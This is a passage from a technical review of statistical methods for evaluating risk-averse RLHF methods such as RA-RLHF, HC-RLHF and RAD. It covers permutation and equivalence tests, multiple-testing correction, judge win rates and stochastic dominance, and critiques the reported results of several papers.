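Welch's test assumes that run scores are normally distributed, and three runs per method are too few to check this. A permutation test doesn't need the assumption. If the objective made no difference, every assignment of the method labels to the six runs would be equally likely. There are 20 ways to label three of the six runs "risk-averse", and p is the share of them that produce a difference at least as large as the observed one, in either direction.

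The most extreme result is that all three runs of one method beat all three of the other. Counting a win by either method, this happens in 2 of the 20 ways to split the six scores between the methods, so the two-sided p-value can't be lower than 0.10. An exact rank test, which replaces the scores with their ranks, has the same minimum.

| Runs per method | Possible arrangements | Lowest two-sided p |
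|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 |

Pairing runs by seed makes the limit stricter, because labels can then be swapped only within a pair. Three pairs have eight possible arrangements, so the minimum p is 0.25.

The individual scores are unpublished, but the reported means and standard deviations limit them, because none of three numbers can be more than 1.155 standard deviations from their mean. On Jigsaw, the best ordinary run scored at most 1.725 and the worst RA-RLHF run at least 1.990. On RealToxicityPrompts, the limits are 2.650 and 2.772. All three RA-RLHF runs therefore beat all three ordinary runs on both tasks, and the exact p is 0.10 for each task. On IMDB, the means and standard deviations imply that RA-RLHF won at least seven of the nine possible pairings of runs, so p is between 0.10 and 0.40.

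Combining the tasks gives a much clearer answer. RA-RLHF won at least 25 of the 27 pairings, which happens in only 13 of the 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 joint arrangements. Doubling that proportion for a two-sided test gives p = 0.003 at most. The two training methods therefore produce different scores on hard prompts, and this conclusion doesn't depend on assuming normality.

### Hard prompts are not the same as bad responses

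The reported tail consists of prompts that score −2.5 or lower on IMDB and +5 or lower on the other tasks. The published figure is the average score of the responses to these prompts, whereas CVaR would average the lowest-scoring responses, whatever their prompts.

Suppose that on hard prompts one policy always scores −1, while another scores +1 four times in five and −4 otherwise. The second policy has the higher average, 0 compared with −1, but its worst tenth of responses averages −4. A rare toxic response to an innocuous prompt wouldn't count in the reported tail. The results show better average behaviour on difficult prompts, but not whether RA-RLHF reduces the rare, serious failures that motivate it.

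The +5 threshold may not be very selective either. On RealToxicityPrompts, the unmodified GPT-2 averaged only 3.58 across all test prompts, so the "tail" could include a large share of those prompts.

The same sentiment classifier supplies the training reward and scores the trained policy's output. In one published example, the prompt calls a film awful and its plot stupid, then breaks off after "The acting". The RA-RLHF policy continues "was fantastic and I loved", which the classifier scores well above the ordinary policy's continuation. A human reader might find the RA-RLHF continuation incoherent.

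### The claim about all prompts

Chaudhary and colleagues also say that RA-RLHF outperforms ordinary RLHF on average over all prompts. Their tables compare the averages for one seed on two tasks. On RealToxicityPrompts, RA-RLHF averaged 4.58 and ordinary RLHF 4.29. On IMDB, with the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J as the policy, RA-RLHF averaged 1.24 and ordinary RLHF 1.01. Because of memory limits, they trained GPT-J in batches of eight and used a fine-tuned GPT-2 as its reference policy. Training covered only 70% of the data.

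One run per method can't show how much these averages vary between runs. As a rough guide, if they vary as much as GPT-2's tail scores, the gap of 0.29 on RealToxicityPrompts is about 3.1 standard errors, which is barely significant given how uncertain the standard deviations of those scores are. The gap of 0.23 on IMDB is about 0.4 standard errors. The claim is therefore plausible for RealToxicityPrompts but unsupported for IMDB.

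The "all prompts" set is also deliberately difficult. Half of the test prompts for the toxicity tasks are toxic, so a method that helps mainly on hard prompts will raise the average more on this set than it would among users who rarely write such prompts.

If both methods had trained to their optimum, it would be surprising for the risk-averse one to have the higher average. When the return includes the KL penalty, the exact risk-neutral optimum for a fixed β already has the highest possible CVaR on each prompt. It also has the highest CVaR when the returns from all prompts are pooled, because no other policy has a smaller average shortfall below any threshold η on any prompt. RA-RLHF can do better only if the measure leaves out the KL penalty, or if training or the network falls short of the optimum. Training on IMDB made about one pass through 25,000 reviews, so it may well have stopped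 before reaching the optimum.

### Distance from the reference policy

The published scores leave out the KL penalty, so RA-RLHF could have gained by moving further from the reference policy. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text, gives indirect evidence about how far each policy moved. On a fixed set of positive reviews, it was 39.64 for the fine-tuned model, 44.32 (0.36) for ordinary RLHF and 47.39 (0.93) for RA-RLHF. Welch's test for the last two gives t = 5.3 and p of about 0.02, so the loss of fluency on IMDB is better established than the gain in the tail.

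Other results fit the same explanation. When Chaudhary and colleagues lowered α on IMDB from 0.4 to 0.3 and then 0.2, the reward rose from 1.57 to 1.74 and then 1.76, while perplexity rose from 46.3 to 47.5 and then 48.6. During training, RA-RLHF earned higher classifier scores than ordinary RLHF but a lower return once the KL penalty was included. Chaudhary and colleagues attribute the lower return to having fewer good responses in each batch, but a larger KL penalty would also lower the return.

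The algorithm tries to control the distance by adjusting the KL coefficient β. After each iteration, it compares the measured KL with a target of 6 and multiplies β by

1 + 0.0128 · e

where e is the relative error, (KL − 6)/6, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2. If KL is too high, β rises and holds the policy back.

RA-RLHF measures KL only on the low-return responses it selects. Even a perfect controller would therefore fix the distance only on those responses, and the overall distance could still differ from that of ordinary RLHF. The controller also adjusts β slowly, by at most 0.26% per iteration, so after 194 iterations a β that started at 0.2 can only be between 0.12 and 0.33. Giving both methods the same target therefore doesn't guarantee that they finish at the same distance.

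### Comparison at equal KL

To separate the effect of the objective from the effect of distance, a researcher can train each method with several values of β and measure every policy's KL on the same held-out prompts. Plotting the tail score against KL gives a curve for each method, and the relevant gap is the one between the curves at the same KL. In this invented example, each row would be an average over several runs:

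| Method | β | KL | Tail score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF | 0.2 | 4 | −1.20 |
| Ordinary RLHF | 0.1 | 7 | −0.50 |
| RA-RLHF | 0.2 | 7 | −0.45 |

RA-RLHF leads by 0.75 at the same β but by only 0.05 at the same KL, so ordinary RLHF with a weaker penalty would give nearly all of the apparent benefit. A larger gap at equal KL would mean that risk-averse training makes better use of the same total change in the policy, for example by changing it more on hard prompts and less on easy ones. Chaudhary and colleagues don't include KL values in their tables, so their results can't be compared this way.

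Zhao and colleagues come closer by plotting the share of bad responses against the average return, which includes a KL penalty for moving away from the reference policy. They count a response as bad if its own score is below −5 or −7, depending on the reward model. They used ten seeds for a model with 135 million parameters and five for one with 1 billion, and they show confidence intervals on both axes. Their method achieved a better trade-off than ordinary reinforcement learning when bad responses were already rare, and it also beat a baseline that drew its low-reward samples from the policy itself. They describe RA-RLHF as similar to that baseline but didn't test RA-RLHF directly. The comparison isn't at equal KL, because two policies with the same average return can still differ in KL. They also used the same reward model to train the policies and to identify the bad responses.

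## Five seeds and many tail fractions: risk-conditioned fine-tuning

With RA-RLHF, a developer who wants a more cautious model has to train a new one. Liu and colleagues published a method in September 2026 that makes the tail fraction α an input, so one policy can answer the same prompt at whatever α the user chooses. For comparison, they trained RA-RLHF policies at several fixed tail fractions, with five seeds each.

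### A policy that takes the tail fraction as an input

Each of the 10,000 training iterations has five steps:

1. Draw eight prompts and give each one a random tail fraction from 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.
2. Sample 32 responses to each prompt at its tail fraction, and compute the regularised reward G of each response.
3. Predict a threshold η for each prompt with a second network, which reads the prompt and the tail fraction.
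4. Find the share s of responses with G at or below η. Adjust the network to raise η if 1 − s/α is positive and to lower it if 1 − s/α is negative.
5. Give each response the weight η − (η − G)₊/α, subtract a further β/α if G is at or below η, and update the policy with PPO.

If α is 0.1 and 8 of the 32 responses lie below the threshold η, then s is 0.25 and 1 − s/α is −1.5, so η falls towards the α-quantile.

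Responses above the threshold all have the same weight, η, so on net the update makes tail responses less likely in proportion to their shortfall, as in the CVaR gradient. The β/α term strengthens this effect, because making a response less likely also lowers its KL penalty and so raises G.

At α = 0.1, only about three of the 32 responses are in the tail, so a quantile estimated from one prompt's responses would be noisy. The threshold network can also learn from similar prompts, but its only input is the average of the prompt's token embeddings, so it can't use word order.

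The policy receives the tail fraction α through a small gating network, which converts it into five weights that add up to 1. These weights mix five sets of low-rank adapters in the attention layers, adding about 1% to the parameters of the smallest model. Stating α in the prompt instead gave less reliable control, even after training.

### Tails within a prompt and tails across a batch

The threshold network also determines which CVaR the method maximises. With a separate threshold for each prompt, the objective is the average of the per-prompt CVaRs. If the network gave every prompt the same threshold, the objective would be the pooled CVaR over all responses, which is never higher than the per-prompt average.

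The two objectives favour different improvements. Suppose an easy prompt and a hard prompt are equally common. Responses to the easy prompt score 3 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, and responses to the hard prompt score −1 with probability 0.8 and −2 otherwise. The table shows CVaR at α = 0.2.

| Policy | Per-prompt CVaR | Pooled CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | −1 | −1.5 |
| Easy prompt's failures improve from 0 to 3 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
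| Hard prompt's usual score improves from −1 to 0 | −1 | −1 |

Rare failures on the easy prompt do not affect pooled CVaR, because even those responses score better than anything the policy writes for the hard one. Per-prompt CVaR does not change when the usual response to the hard prompt improves. A developer worried about rare failures on ordinary requests would want the per-prompt version, while one worried about requests that the model handles badly every time would want the pooled version.

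This difference affects the comparison with RA-RLHF. Liu and colleagues trained the RA-RLHF policies with Chaudhary and colleagues' code, which selects the lowest returns across a batch. They then evaluated all policies by per-prompt CVaR, which only the new method optimises in training. This measure averages the lowest scores among 64 responses to each prompt.

### Policies trained at 0.1 and 0.9

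The main experiments use Pythia-70M, a very small model from 2023. On Safe-RLHF, a set of potentially harmful requests, the score is the negative of a harmfulness cost. On IMDB, the score is the probability that a classifier assigns to positive sentiment, and on RealToxicityPrompts it is the negative of the probability of toxicity.

The table compares the RA-RLHF policies trained at α = 0.1 and α = 0.9, with reported standard deviations in brackets. The p-values are from Welch's test on these rounded figures.

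| Benchmark | Evaluated at | Trained at 0.1 | Trained at 0.9 | p | Holm-adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-RLHF | 0.2 | 8.48 (0.23) | 5.57 (0.22) | < 0.000001 | < 0.000001 |
| IMDB | 0.2 | 0.66 (0.26) | 0.29 (0.25) | 0.051 | 0.15 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 0.2 | −0.105 (0.036) | −0.292 (0.063) | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Safe-RLHF | 0.8 | 9.14 (0.20) | 8.74 (0.22) | 0.017 | 0.07 |
| IMDB | 0.8 | 0.79 (0.25) | 0.89 (0.26) | 0.55 | 1 |
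| RealToxicityPrompts | 0.8 | −0.086 (0.021) | −0.094 (0.037) | 0.69 | 1 |

At α = 0.2, the more risk-averse policy scores higher on all three benchmarks. The gap is 20 standard errors on Safe-RLHF but borderline significant on IMDB.

At α = 0.8 the order should reverse, because training at 0.9 uses nearly the whole distribution. It reverses only on IMDB, where the gap is well within the noise. On Safe-RLHF the policy trained at 0.1 is still ahead, so it isn't behind at any tail fraction in the table. The policy trained at 0.9 may have stopped further from its optimum, or the one trained at 0.1 may have moved further from the reference policy. KL values would help distinguish these explanations, but the results tables don't give them.

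Comparing the adjustable policy's scores across tail fractions is a poor test of control, because any policy's CVaR rises with α even if its behaviour never changes. Liu and colleagues therefore also varied the α given to the policy but always evaluated at α = 0.2. As the input α rose from 0.16 to 0.46, the score fell from 8.55 to 6.12 on Safe-RLHF and from 0.66 to 0.50 on IMDB. So the input changes the policy's behaviour in the intended direction, although this objective has the same exact optimum at every tail fraction.

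### Holm's correction for several tests

If no real differences existed, six independent tests at the 5% level would still produce at least one significant result 26% of the time. The full results table has 11 methods and 12 columns, which allows 660 pairwise comparisons. About 33 of them would be significant by chance.

Holm's method limits the probability of at least one false positive to 5%. It sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/6, the next with 0.05/5, then 0.05/4 and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds its threshold. In the table, the two smallest p-values pass. The method stops at the third, Safe-RLHF at α = 0.8, because its p-value of 0.017 is above 0.0125. The adjusted p-values are the smallest p-value multiplied by 6, the next by 5 and so on, with each raised to the one before it if it would otherwise be lower, and capped at 1.

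Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, gives a short proof that Holm's method has at most a 0.05 probability of rejecting any true hypothesis. Suppose N of the hypotheses of no difference are true. The probability that any of their p-values is at or below 0.05/N is at most N × 0.05/N = 0.05. If all of their p-values are above 0.05/N, Holm's method rejects none of them, because at least N hypotheses remain until it rejects a true one, which keeps its threshold at or below 0.05/N.

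The proof doesn't require independent tests, which matters because the same trained policies appear at both values of α. The simpler Bonferroni correction compares all six p-values with 0.05/6, and Holm's method rejects every hypothesis that Bonferroni rejects. But Holm's method only corrects for the tests in the list. A researcher who looks at all 660 comparisons and then tests the six most striking ones still has to correct for 660.

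### What the five seeds vary

These tests assume that the standard deviations measure variation between training runs. Liu and colleagues say that they trained all models with five random seeds, but not whether the seed also changes how the data is split or how responses are sampled during evaluation. Their table also gives standard deviations of 0.08 to 0.16 for the untrained base model, and these can't come from training.

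Evaluation noise is unlikely to explain the standard deviation of 0.09 across seeds. A per-prompt CVaR on IMDB lies between 0 and 1, so its standard deviation across prompts can't be much above 0.5. With 1,000 test prompts, the standard error of the average would be at most about 0.016, even if each seed used new prompts. Evaluation noise alone could produce a standard deviation of 0.09 only with about 30 prompts or fewer.

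The standard deviations also repeat across benchmarks. At tail fractions of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the base model's are 0.09, 0.10, 0.08 and 0.16 on Safe-RLHF, the same on IMDB and, after rounding, the same on RealToxicityPrompts. Those for the untrained model with a risk instruction in its prompt also match across the benchmarks. There is no evident reason for these matches, since the scores come from three different models and the harmfulness cost isn't confined to values between 0 and 1, as the probabilities are.

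At least one of the spreads can't be a standard deviation over five runs. For the RA-RLHF policies trained and evaluated at α = 0.8 on IMDB, the table gives a mean of 0.91 and a standard deviation of 0.24. Five numbers between 0 and 1 with that mean can't have a standard deviation above about 0.21.

### Averages that contradict each other

Some of the means are inconsistent too. With 64 responses per prompt, CVaR at α = 0.6 is the average of the lowest 39 scores, and CVaR at α = 0.8 is the average of the lowest 52. For the policy trained at 0.9 on IMDB, these averages are 0.69 and 0.89. The lowest 39 scores add up to 26.9 and the lowest 52 to 46.3, so the 13 scores in between would have to average 1.49, but each score is a probability and can't exceed 1. If the average at α = 0.6 is 0.69, the average at α = 0.8 can be at most 0.77. Averaging over prompts and training runs doesn't change this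 limit.

The same policy's results on RealToxicityPrompts have a similar problem. Its lowest 26 scores add up to −4.97 and its lowest 39 to −4.72, but the scores are never positive, so including 13 more can't raise the total. On Safe-RLHF, the policy trained at 0.1 averages 9.82 on the responses ranked 27th to 39th from the bottom, but 9.38 on those ranked 40th to 52nd, which should score higher.

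The figures could be compatible if each tail fraction was evaluated with separately trained policies or very different prompts, but Liu and colleagues describe neither. Otherwise the table contains errors. The p-values above are therefore only worked examples. A reader would need the score of each training run, and preferably of each response, to rely on them.

### Larger models

Liu and colleagues repeated the experiments with Pythia-2.8B on all three benchmarks and with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a 2024 model, on Safe-RLHF. Evaluated at α = 0.2 on Safe-RLHF, the RA-RLHF policies trained at 0.1 and 0.9 scored as follows:

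| Model | Trained at 0.1 | Trained at 0.9 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 8.48 | 5.57 | 2.91 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 8.53 | 5.62 | 2.91 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8.59 | 5.68 | 2.91 |

The agreement extends beyond these rows. For the base model, the prompted model and the five fixed policies, all 84 Pythia-2.8B means equal the corresponding Pythia-70M means plus a constant, which is 0.05 on Safe-RLHF, 0.01 on IMDB and 0.005 on RealToxicityPrompts. The 28 corresponding Llama means are all between 0.11 and 0.13 above those for Pythia-70M.

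Given the reported variation between seeds, a five-run average has a standard error of about 0.1 on Safe-RLHF. Separate experiments would therefore be unlikely to reproduce a whole pattern of means to within 0.01, especially with models of such different sizes. Liu and colleagues present the larger models' results as evidence that the method scales, but we shouldn't count them as independent replications until someone explains the constant shifts.

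### Showing that two methods are equivalent

Liu and colleagues call their adjustable policy "comparable" to a set of RA-RLHF policies, each trained for the tail fraction at which they evaluate it. On IMDB at α = 0.2, the adjustable policy scores 0.67 (0.19) and the matching RA-RLHF policy scores 0.68 (0.26). Welch's test gives p = 0.95, but this isn't evidence that the two perform equally, because runs vary so much that the test would miss most differences of practical importance.

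An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof by starting from the hypothesis that the methods differ by at least a margin δ in either direction. The researcher first chooses δ as the smallest difference that would matter. Rejecting the hypothesis establishes that the methods are equivalent within that margin. The standard procedure, two one-sided tests, checks separately that the difference is above −δ and below δ. Both tests succeed at the 5% level exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference, which leaves 5% on each side, lies between −δ and δ. Hemerik explains that the two tests need no correction for multiple testing because the true difference can't be both below −δ and above δ.

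Suppose the margin is a tenth of the gap between the policies trained at 0.1 and 0.9. For Safe-RLHF at α = 0.2, that is 0.29:

1. The adjustable policy scores 8.54 (0.16) and the matching RA-RLHF policy 8.58 (0.19), a difference of −0.04.
2. The standard error is √(0.16²/5 + 0.19²/5) = 0.111.
3. With 7.8 degrees of freedom, the multiplier for a 90% interval is 1.87, so the interval is −0.04 ± 0.21, or −0.25 to 0.17.
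4. This lies within ±0.29, so the methods are equivalent by this standard, if the published figures are right.

| Benchmark | Difference | 90% interval | Margin | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-RLHF | −0.04 | −0.25 to 0.17 | 0.29 | Yes |
| IMDB | −0.01 | −0.28 to 0.26 | 0.037 | Not shown |
| RealToxicityPrompts | −0.001 | −0.045 to 0.043 | 0.019 | Not shown |

The result depends on the margin, so researchers should fix the margin before seeing the data, which did not happen here. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) avoids choosing a margin by reporting the smallest one that the data support. For IMDB that would be 0.28, about three quarters of the gap between the policies trained at 0.1 and 0.9.

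A real difference can also be small enough to count as equivalence. In *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026), listeners rated a small model trained by reinforcement learning against GPT-4o mini on a five-point scale. The 90% interval for the difference, 0.002 to 0.229, excludes zero but lies within the chosen margin of 0.25, so the difference is probably real but too small to matter by that standard.

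Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, show how many training runs a claim of equivalence can need. In an earlier comparison of two methods for training image models, with two runs each, the average scores differed by less than 0.006, but an equivalence test with a margin of 0.01 gave p = 0.33. Their simulations suggest that a study with two runs per method would have established equivalence only about 3% of the time, and that 80% power required 12 runs per method even if the methods were identical.

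If the true difference is zero, their formula for 80% power is approximately

runs per method = 8.56 · (s₁² + s₂²) / δ²

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations between runs. For IMDB, with the reported spreads and a margin of 0.037, this gives about 650 runs per method. Halving the margin would quadruple the number.

Liu and colleagues also say that the adjustable policy usually outperforms the best of the five fixed RA-RLHF policies. Its largest lead in the main table is 0.06, on Safe-RLHF at α = 0.2, which is less than half a standard error. These results don't show that it is better or, on IMDB, that it is equally good.

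### Win rates from a model judge

To reduce the dependence on the scoring models used in training, Liu and colleagues had Gemma 4, a 31-billion-parameter model from Google, rate responses for safety from 0 to 10. They then calculated how often each method beat the adjustable policy. The matching RA-RLHF policies had these win rates:

| Benchmark | α = 0.2 | α = 0.4 | α = 0.6 | α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
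| Safe-RLHF | 56.4% | 53.2% | 52.9% | 52.5% |
| IMDB | 51.2% | 53.8% | 51.2% | 51.3% |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 49.3% | 51.4% | 50.8% | 53.5% |

Win rates this close to 50% need very large samples. To detect a true win rate w with 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of independent comparisons is

n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(w(1 − w))) / (w − 0.5)]²

This gives a required sample of about 13,600 comparisons for w = 0.512 and about 480 for w = 0.564. Liu and colleagues don't say how many comparisons they made, so we can't tell from the table alone which rates differ significantly from 50%.

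The matching RA-RLHF policies are ahead in 11 of the 12 cells. If the cells were independent, a two-sided sign test would give p = 0.006. They aren't independent, because the same adjustable policies appear in all four columns for a benchmark. Still, the pattern suggests that policies trained at a single tail fraction may have a small advantage.

Comparisons may not be independent either. Sampling 64 responses to each of 213 prompts would give over 13,600 comparisons, but results for the same prompt tend to be similar. If the correlation between results for the same prompt is 0.1, those comparisons carry only as much information as about 1,900 independent ones.

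Liu and colleagues don't say how they count ties, which matters because a scale from 0 to 10 is likely to produce many of them. Suppose a method wins 21.2% of comparisons, loses 18.8% and ties 60%. Its win rate is 51.2% if each tie counts as half a win, 53% if ties are dropped, and 21.2% if only outright wins count. The choice between the first two changes the reported win rate but barely affects the strength of the evidence, because both need about 5,400 comparisons, including ties, for 80% power.

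Random mistakes by the judge pull win rates towards 50%. If the judge picks the wrong response 20% of the time, a true win rate of 52% appears as 51.2%. A consistent bias is more serious. If two policies are equally safe but the judge's bias towards longer refusals gives one of them a win rate of 51.2%, a study with 13,600 comparisons has an 80% chance of showing a significant difference, and a larger study has a higher chance. People would have to rate a sample of the same responses to reveal such a bias.

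The judge may also be measuring the wrong thing, because it was instructed to assess safety, whereas the IMDB policies were trained to produce positive sentiment. A win rate also reveals little about the tail, because it ignores how much better or worse each answer is. A policy that gives slightly safer answers 95% of the time and disastrous ones 5% of the time would have a win rate of 95%.

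## Comparing whole reward distributions: dominance and chosen quantiles

A win rate, a mean and a CVaR at one tail fraction each reduce a policy's scores to a single number, and two of these measures can rank the same policies in opposite orders. Stochastic dominance compares the whole distributions, so its ranking doesn't depend on the choice of summary, but it can rank only some pairs of policies.

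### First- and second-order dominance

Policy A first-order dominates policy B if every quantile of A's reward distribution is at least as high as the same quantile of B's. Anyone who prefers higher rewards then has no reason to choose B over A, whatever their attitude to risk.

Second-order dominance is a weaker condition than first-order dominance. It requires A's CVaR to be at least as high as B's for every tail fraction α. First-order dominance implies this because CVaR is the average of the quantiles below α. Under second-order dominance, A is at least as good as B for anyone who is risk-averse or risk-neutral. A policy with a lower mean can never dominate, because CVaR at α = 1 is the mean.

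Each policy in the table produces four equally common scores.

| Policy | Scores | CVaR at α = 0.25 | CVaR at α = 0.5 | CVaR at α = 0.75 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 4, 6, 10 | 0 | 2 | 3.3 | 5 |
| B | 2, 4, 5, 7 | 2 | 3 | 3.7 | 4.5 |
| C | 3, 4, 6, 7 | 3 | 3.5 | 4.3 | 5 |

C dominates B at first order but dominates A only at second order, because A's best score is higher. Neither A nor B dominates the other, even at second order. B has the higher CVaR for tail fractions below 0.83, and A has the higher CVaR above that, so the choice between them depends on attitude to risk, and more data would not settle it.

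Dominance compares pooled scores without matching them by prompt. If policy A scores 2 on one prompt and 0 on another, it dominates policy B, which scores 0 and 1 on the same prompts, even though A is worse on the second prompt. Bradley-Terry scores also include an arbitrary constant for each prompt, which affects pooled quantiles but cancels in a difference in means over the same prompts.

### HC-RLHF: a limit on average cost

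Safe RLHF (2023) learns a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm from separate human judgements. It trains the policy to maximise reward while keeping average cost at or below a limit τ. A policy that meets the limit on its training prompts may still exceed it on new ones.

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a statistical test. Their method, HC-RLHF, has three steps:

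1. Set aside some of the prompts for a safety test.
2. On the rest, train the policy to maximise reward subject to (mean cost) + K · (standard deviation of cost) ≤ τ. The factor K makes the limit stricter than necessary, so that the policy is likely to pass the test.
3. Generate responses to the m reserved prompts and compute an upper bound on average cost, (sample mean) + t · (sample standard deviation)/√m. Release the policy if the bound is within the limit, and otherwise return "No Solution Found".

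Here t is the one-sided threshold from the t-distribution for a chosen error rate δ. The null hypothesis is that the average cost exceeds τ. Rejecting it supports the conclusion that the average cost, measured with the learned cost model on prompts of the same kind, is within the limit. If the bound is valid, the probability that the method releases a policy that breaks the limit is at most δ.

The test does not measure the tail directly. Suppose 99% of responses have a cost of −1 and 1% have a cost of 50. The average is −0.49, and with 4,000 prompts and δ = 0.1 the upper bound is about −0.39. The policy therefore passes the test with a limit of 0, even though one response in a hundred is very harmful.

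The training step is more risk-averse than the test, because it penalises variation in cost. K depends on the batch size and the number of reserved prompts. With a batch of 64 and 4,000 reserved prompts, K would be about 0.69 under the recommended settings. For normally distributed costs, the constraint would then limit the mean of the worst 57% of responses.

Chittepu and colleagues measured the failure rate in 30 trials with Qwen2-1.5B, each with 1,000 resampled training prompts, a limit of 0 and δ = 0.1. None of the policies broke the limit. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 independent trials would produce no failures only 4% of the time, so the result narrowly supports the claimed rate. But every policy also passed the safety test, so the experiment didn't show that the test can reject an unsafe one.

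They then compared five limits with Llama-3.2-3B, training one policy per method at each limit. HC-RLHF met all five. Safe RLHF met limits of 0, −4 and −7 but not −9 or −12. Two failures in five single runs are weak evidence of a difference between the methods, and Safe RLHF trains to the limit with no margin, so noise can push a policy over it. Training Safe RLHF with a slightly stricter limit might have given it the same safety margin as HC-RLHF. HC-RLHF's algorithm, as printed, compares the upper bound with 0 rather than with the limit τ, which would make the test too lenient for negative limits.

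GPT-4 compared responses from HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF to 100 prompts. It rated HC-RLHF's response more helpful for 55 prompts and Safe RLHF's for 30, with 15 ties. It rated HC-RLHF's response more harmless for 46 prompts and Safe RLHF's for 29, with 25 ties. A sign test that excludes ties gives p of about 0.01 for helpfulness and 0.06 for harmlessness.

A cost limit of 0 also makes sense only if zero is the boundary between safe and unsafe responses. Safe RLHF adds terms to the cost model's loss that push the costs of harmful responses above zero and those of harmless ones below it. Chittepu and colleagues drop those terms and use the plain Bradley-Terry loss, which determines only differences in cost, so zero need not be that boundary.

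A high-confidence guarantee can cover the tail instead of the mean. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) controls any weighted average of a model's loss quantiles, including CVaR. The method calibrates an existing model without access to its weights and corrects for the gap between automated scores and human judgements of harm.

### Quantile-Guided Alignment: targets at chosen quantiles

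Quantile-Guided Alignment is Wang and colleagues' method for improving chosen quantiles. Developers can set targets at several quantiles and for several rewards at once, and the method enforces them by augmenting the reward.

A developer can meet a quantile target by changing the reward, because the target is also a limit on an average. The 0.05 quantile is at least 2 exactly when no more than 5% of responses score below 2. The developer can therefore add a bonus b to every response that scores 2 or more and raise b until no more than 5% score below 2.

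Suppose that for one prompt the optimal policy without a bonus has a 12% chance of scoring below 2. Under a KL penalty of strength β, adding a bonus b for responses that score at least 2 multiplies the odds of such a response by exp(b/β). To reduce the 12% to 5%, the odds must rise from 88:12 to 95:5, a factor of 2.6, so b must be about 0.95β.

The bonus reduces the probability of all low-scoring responses by the same factor, so the ratio between the probability of a response that scores −10 and that of one that scores 1.9 doesn't change. A single quantile target therefore controls how often failures occur but not how bad they are.

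Wang and colleagues tested the method on conversation and code generation. They report significantly better quality at the targeted tails and no loss of overall performance.

### RAD: a constraint on the cost distribution

Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD) replaces Safe RLHF's limit on average cost with a comparison of whole cost distributions. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, require

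L = ∫ (Q_ref(q) − Q_π(q))₊ dq ≥ κ

where Q_ref and Q_π are the cost quantiles of the reference policy and the policy in training. L adds up the gaps at the quantiles where the new policy has the lower cost and ignores the others.

To make L differentiable, RAD treats it as an optimal transport problem, which looks for the way of turning one distribution into another with the lowest average penalty. Matching a new cost x with a reference cost y gives a penalty of (y − x)₊. If the new costs are 1 and 4 and the reference costs are 3 and 9, matching them in order gives penalties of 2 and 5, an average of 3.5. Crossing the pairs gives 8 and 0, an average of 4. No other matching has a lower average than matching in order, so the lowest average penalty equals L. RAD then adds an entropy term, which spreads each cost over several partners and smooths the result. Sinkhorn iteration finds the matching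 by repeatedly rescaling the rows and columns of a table until their totals are right.

The constraint encourages dominance but does not guarantee it. Suppose half of the cost quantiles fall by 30 points, the worst tenth rise by 50 and the others stay the same. L is then 15, which satisfies the constraint when κ = 10, even though the worst tenth of responses have become far more harmful. Chittepu and colleagues prove that risk falls by at least κ if no quantile gets worse, and they expect any worsening to shrink during training.

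L is also never smaller than the fall in average cost. In the experiments, the reference policy's average cost was about 0, κ was 10 and Safe RLHF's limit was −10. RAD's basic constraint was therefore looser than Safe RLHF's, because any policy that met Safe RLHF's limit would also have met RAD's constraint.

RAD becomes explicitly risk-averse when it weights the harmful quantiles more heavily. If all the weight is on the most harmful α share of responses, differences in weighted quantiles become differences in CVaR. Other weightings increase smoothly towards the harmful end.

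The policy gradient gives each response a bonus for every cost quantile of the current policy that the response does not exceed. An exact gradient would also divide each bonus by the probability density of costs at that quantile, but the printed formula omits this factor. With equal weights and every quantile below the reference, the exact bonuses add up to a constant minus the cost, which is an ordinary cost penalty. Without the density, they add up to the response's rank, so a response at the 99th percentile of cost receives almost the same bonus as one at the 95th, however much more harmful it is.

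Chittepu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with three seeds per method on BeaverTails, a dataset in which people judged helpfulness and harm separately. The table compares seven weightings with Safe RLHF, which produced 93% safe responses according to the cost model. Positive numbers in the third column mean lower weighted risk than Safe RLHF. Standard deviations over seeds are in brackets, and the p-values come from a t-test on the published figures.

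| RAD weighting | Safe responses | Reduction in weighted risk | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 92% (5) | 7.9 (11.2) | 0.35 |
| One quantile | 88% (10) | −3.0 (10.9) | 0.69 |
| CVaR | 97% (0) | 56.6 (10.4) | 0.01 |
| Linear | 94% (3) | −0.5 (11.6) | 0.95 |
| Wang | 96% (0) | 27.9 (15.0) | 0.08 |
| Power | 96% (1) | 9.5 (8.7) | 0.20 |
| Exponential | 96% (1) | 22.2 (10.0) | 0.06 |

The reductions use differently scaled weights, so they can't be compared between rows. Only the CVaR version has a significant reduction before correction, and Holm's correction for seven tests raises its p-value to 0.08. The same version had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF (p = 0.02) and lower helpfulness rewards, the usual trade-off for a risk-averse objective.

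The uniform and CVaR versions differ only in their weights, so comparing them would best isolate the effect of risk aversion. Their shares of safe responses, 92% and 97%, are about 1.7 standard errors apart. "Safe" is also hard to interpret here, because this cost model uses the plain Bradley-Terry loss too. The untrained reference policy's costs averaged about 0, and 55% of its responses counted as safe, as one would expect if zero were just near the middle of its costs.

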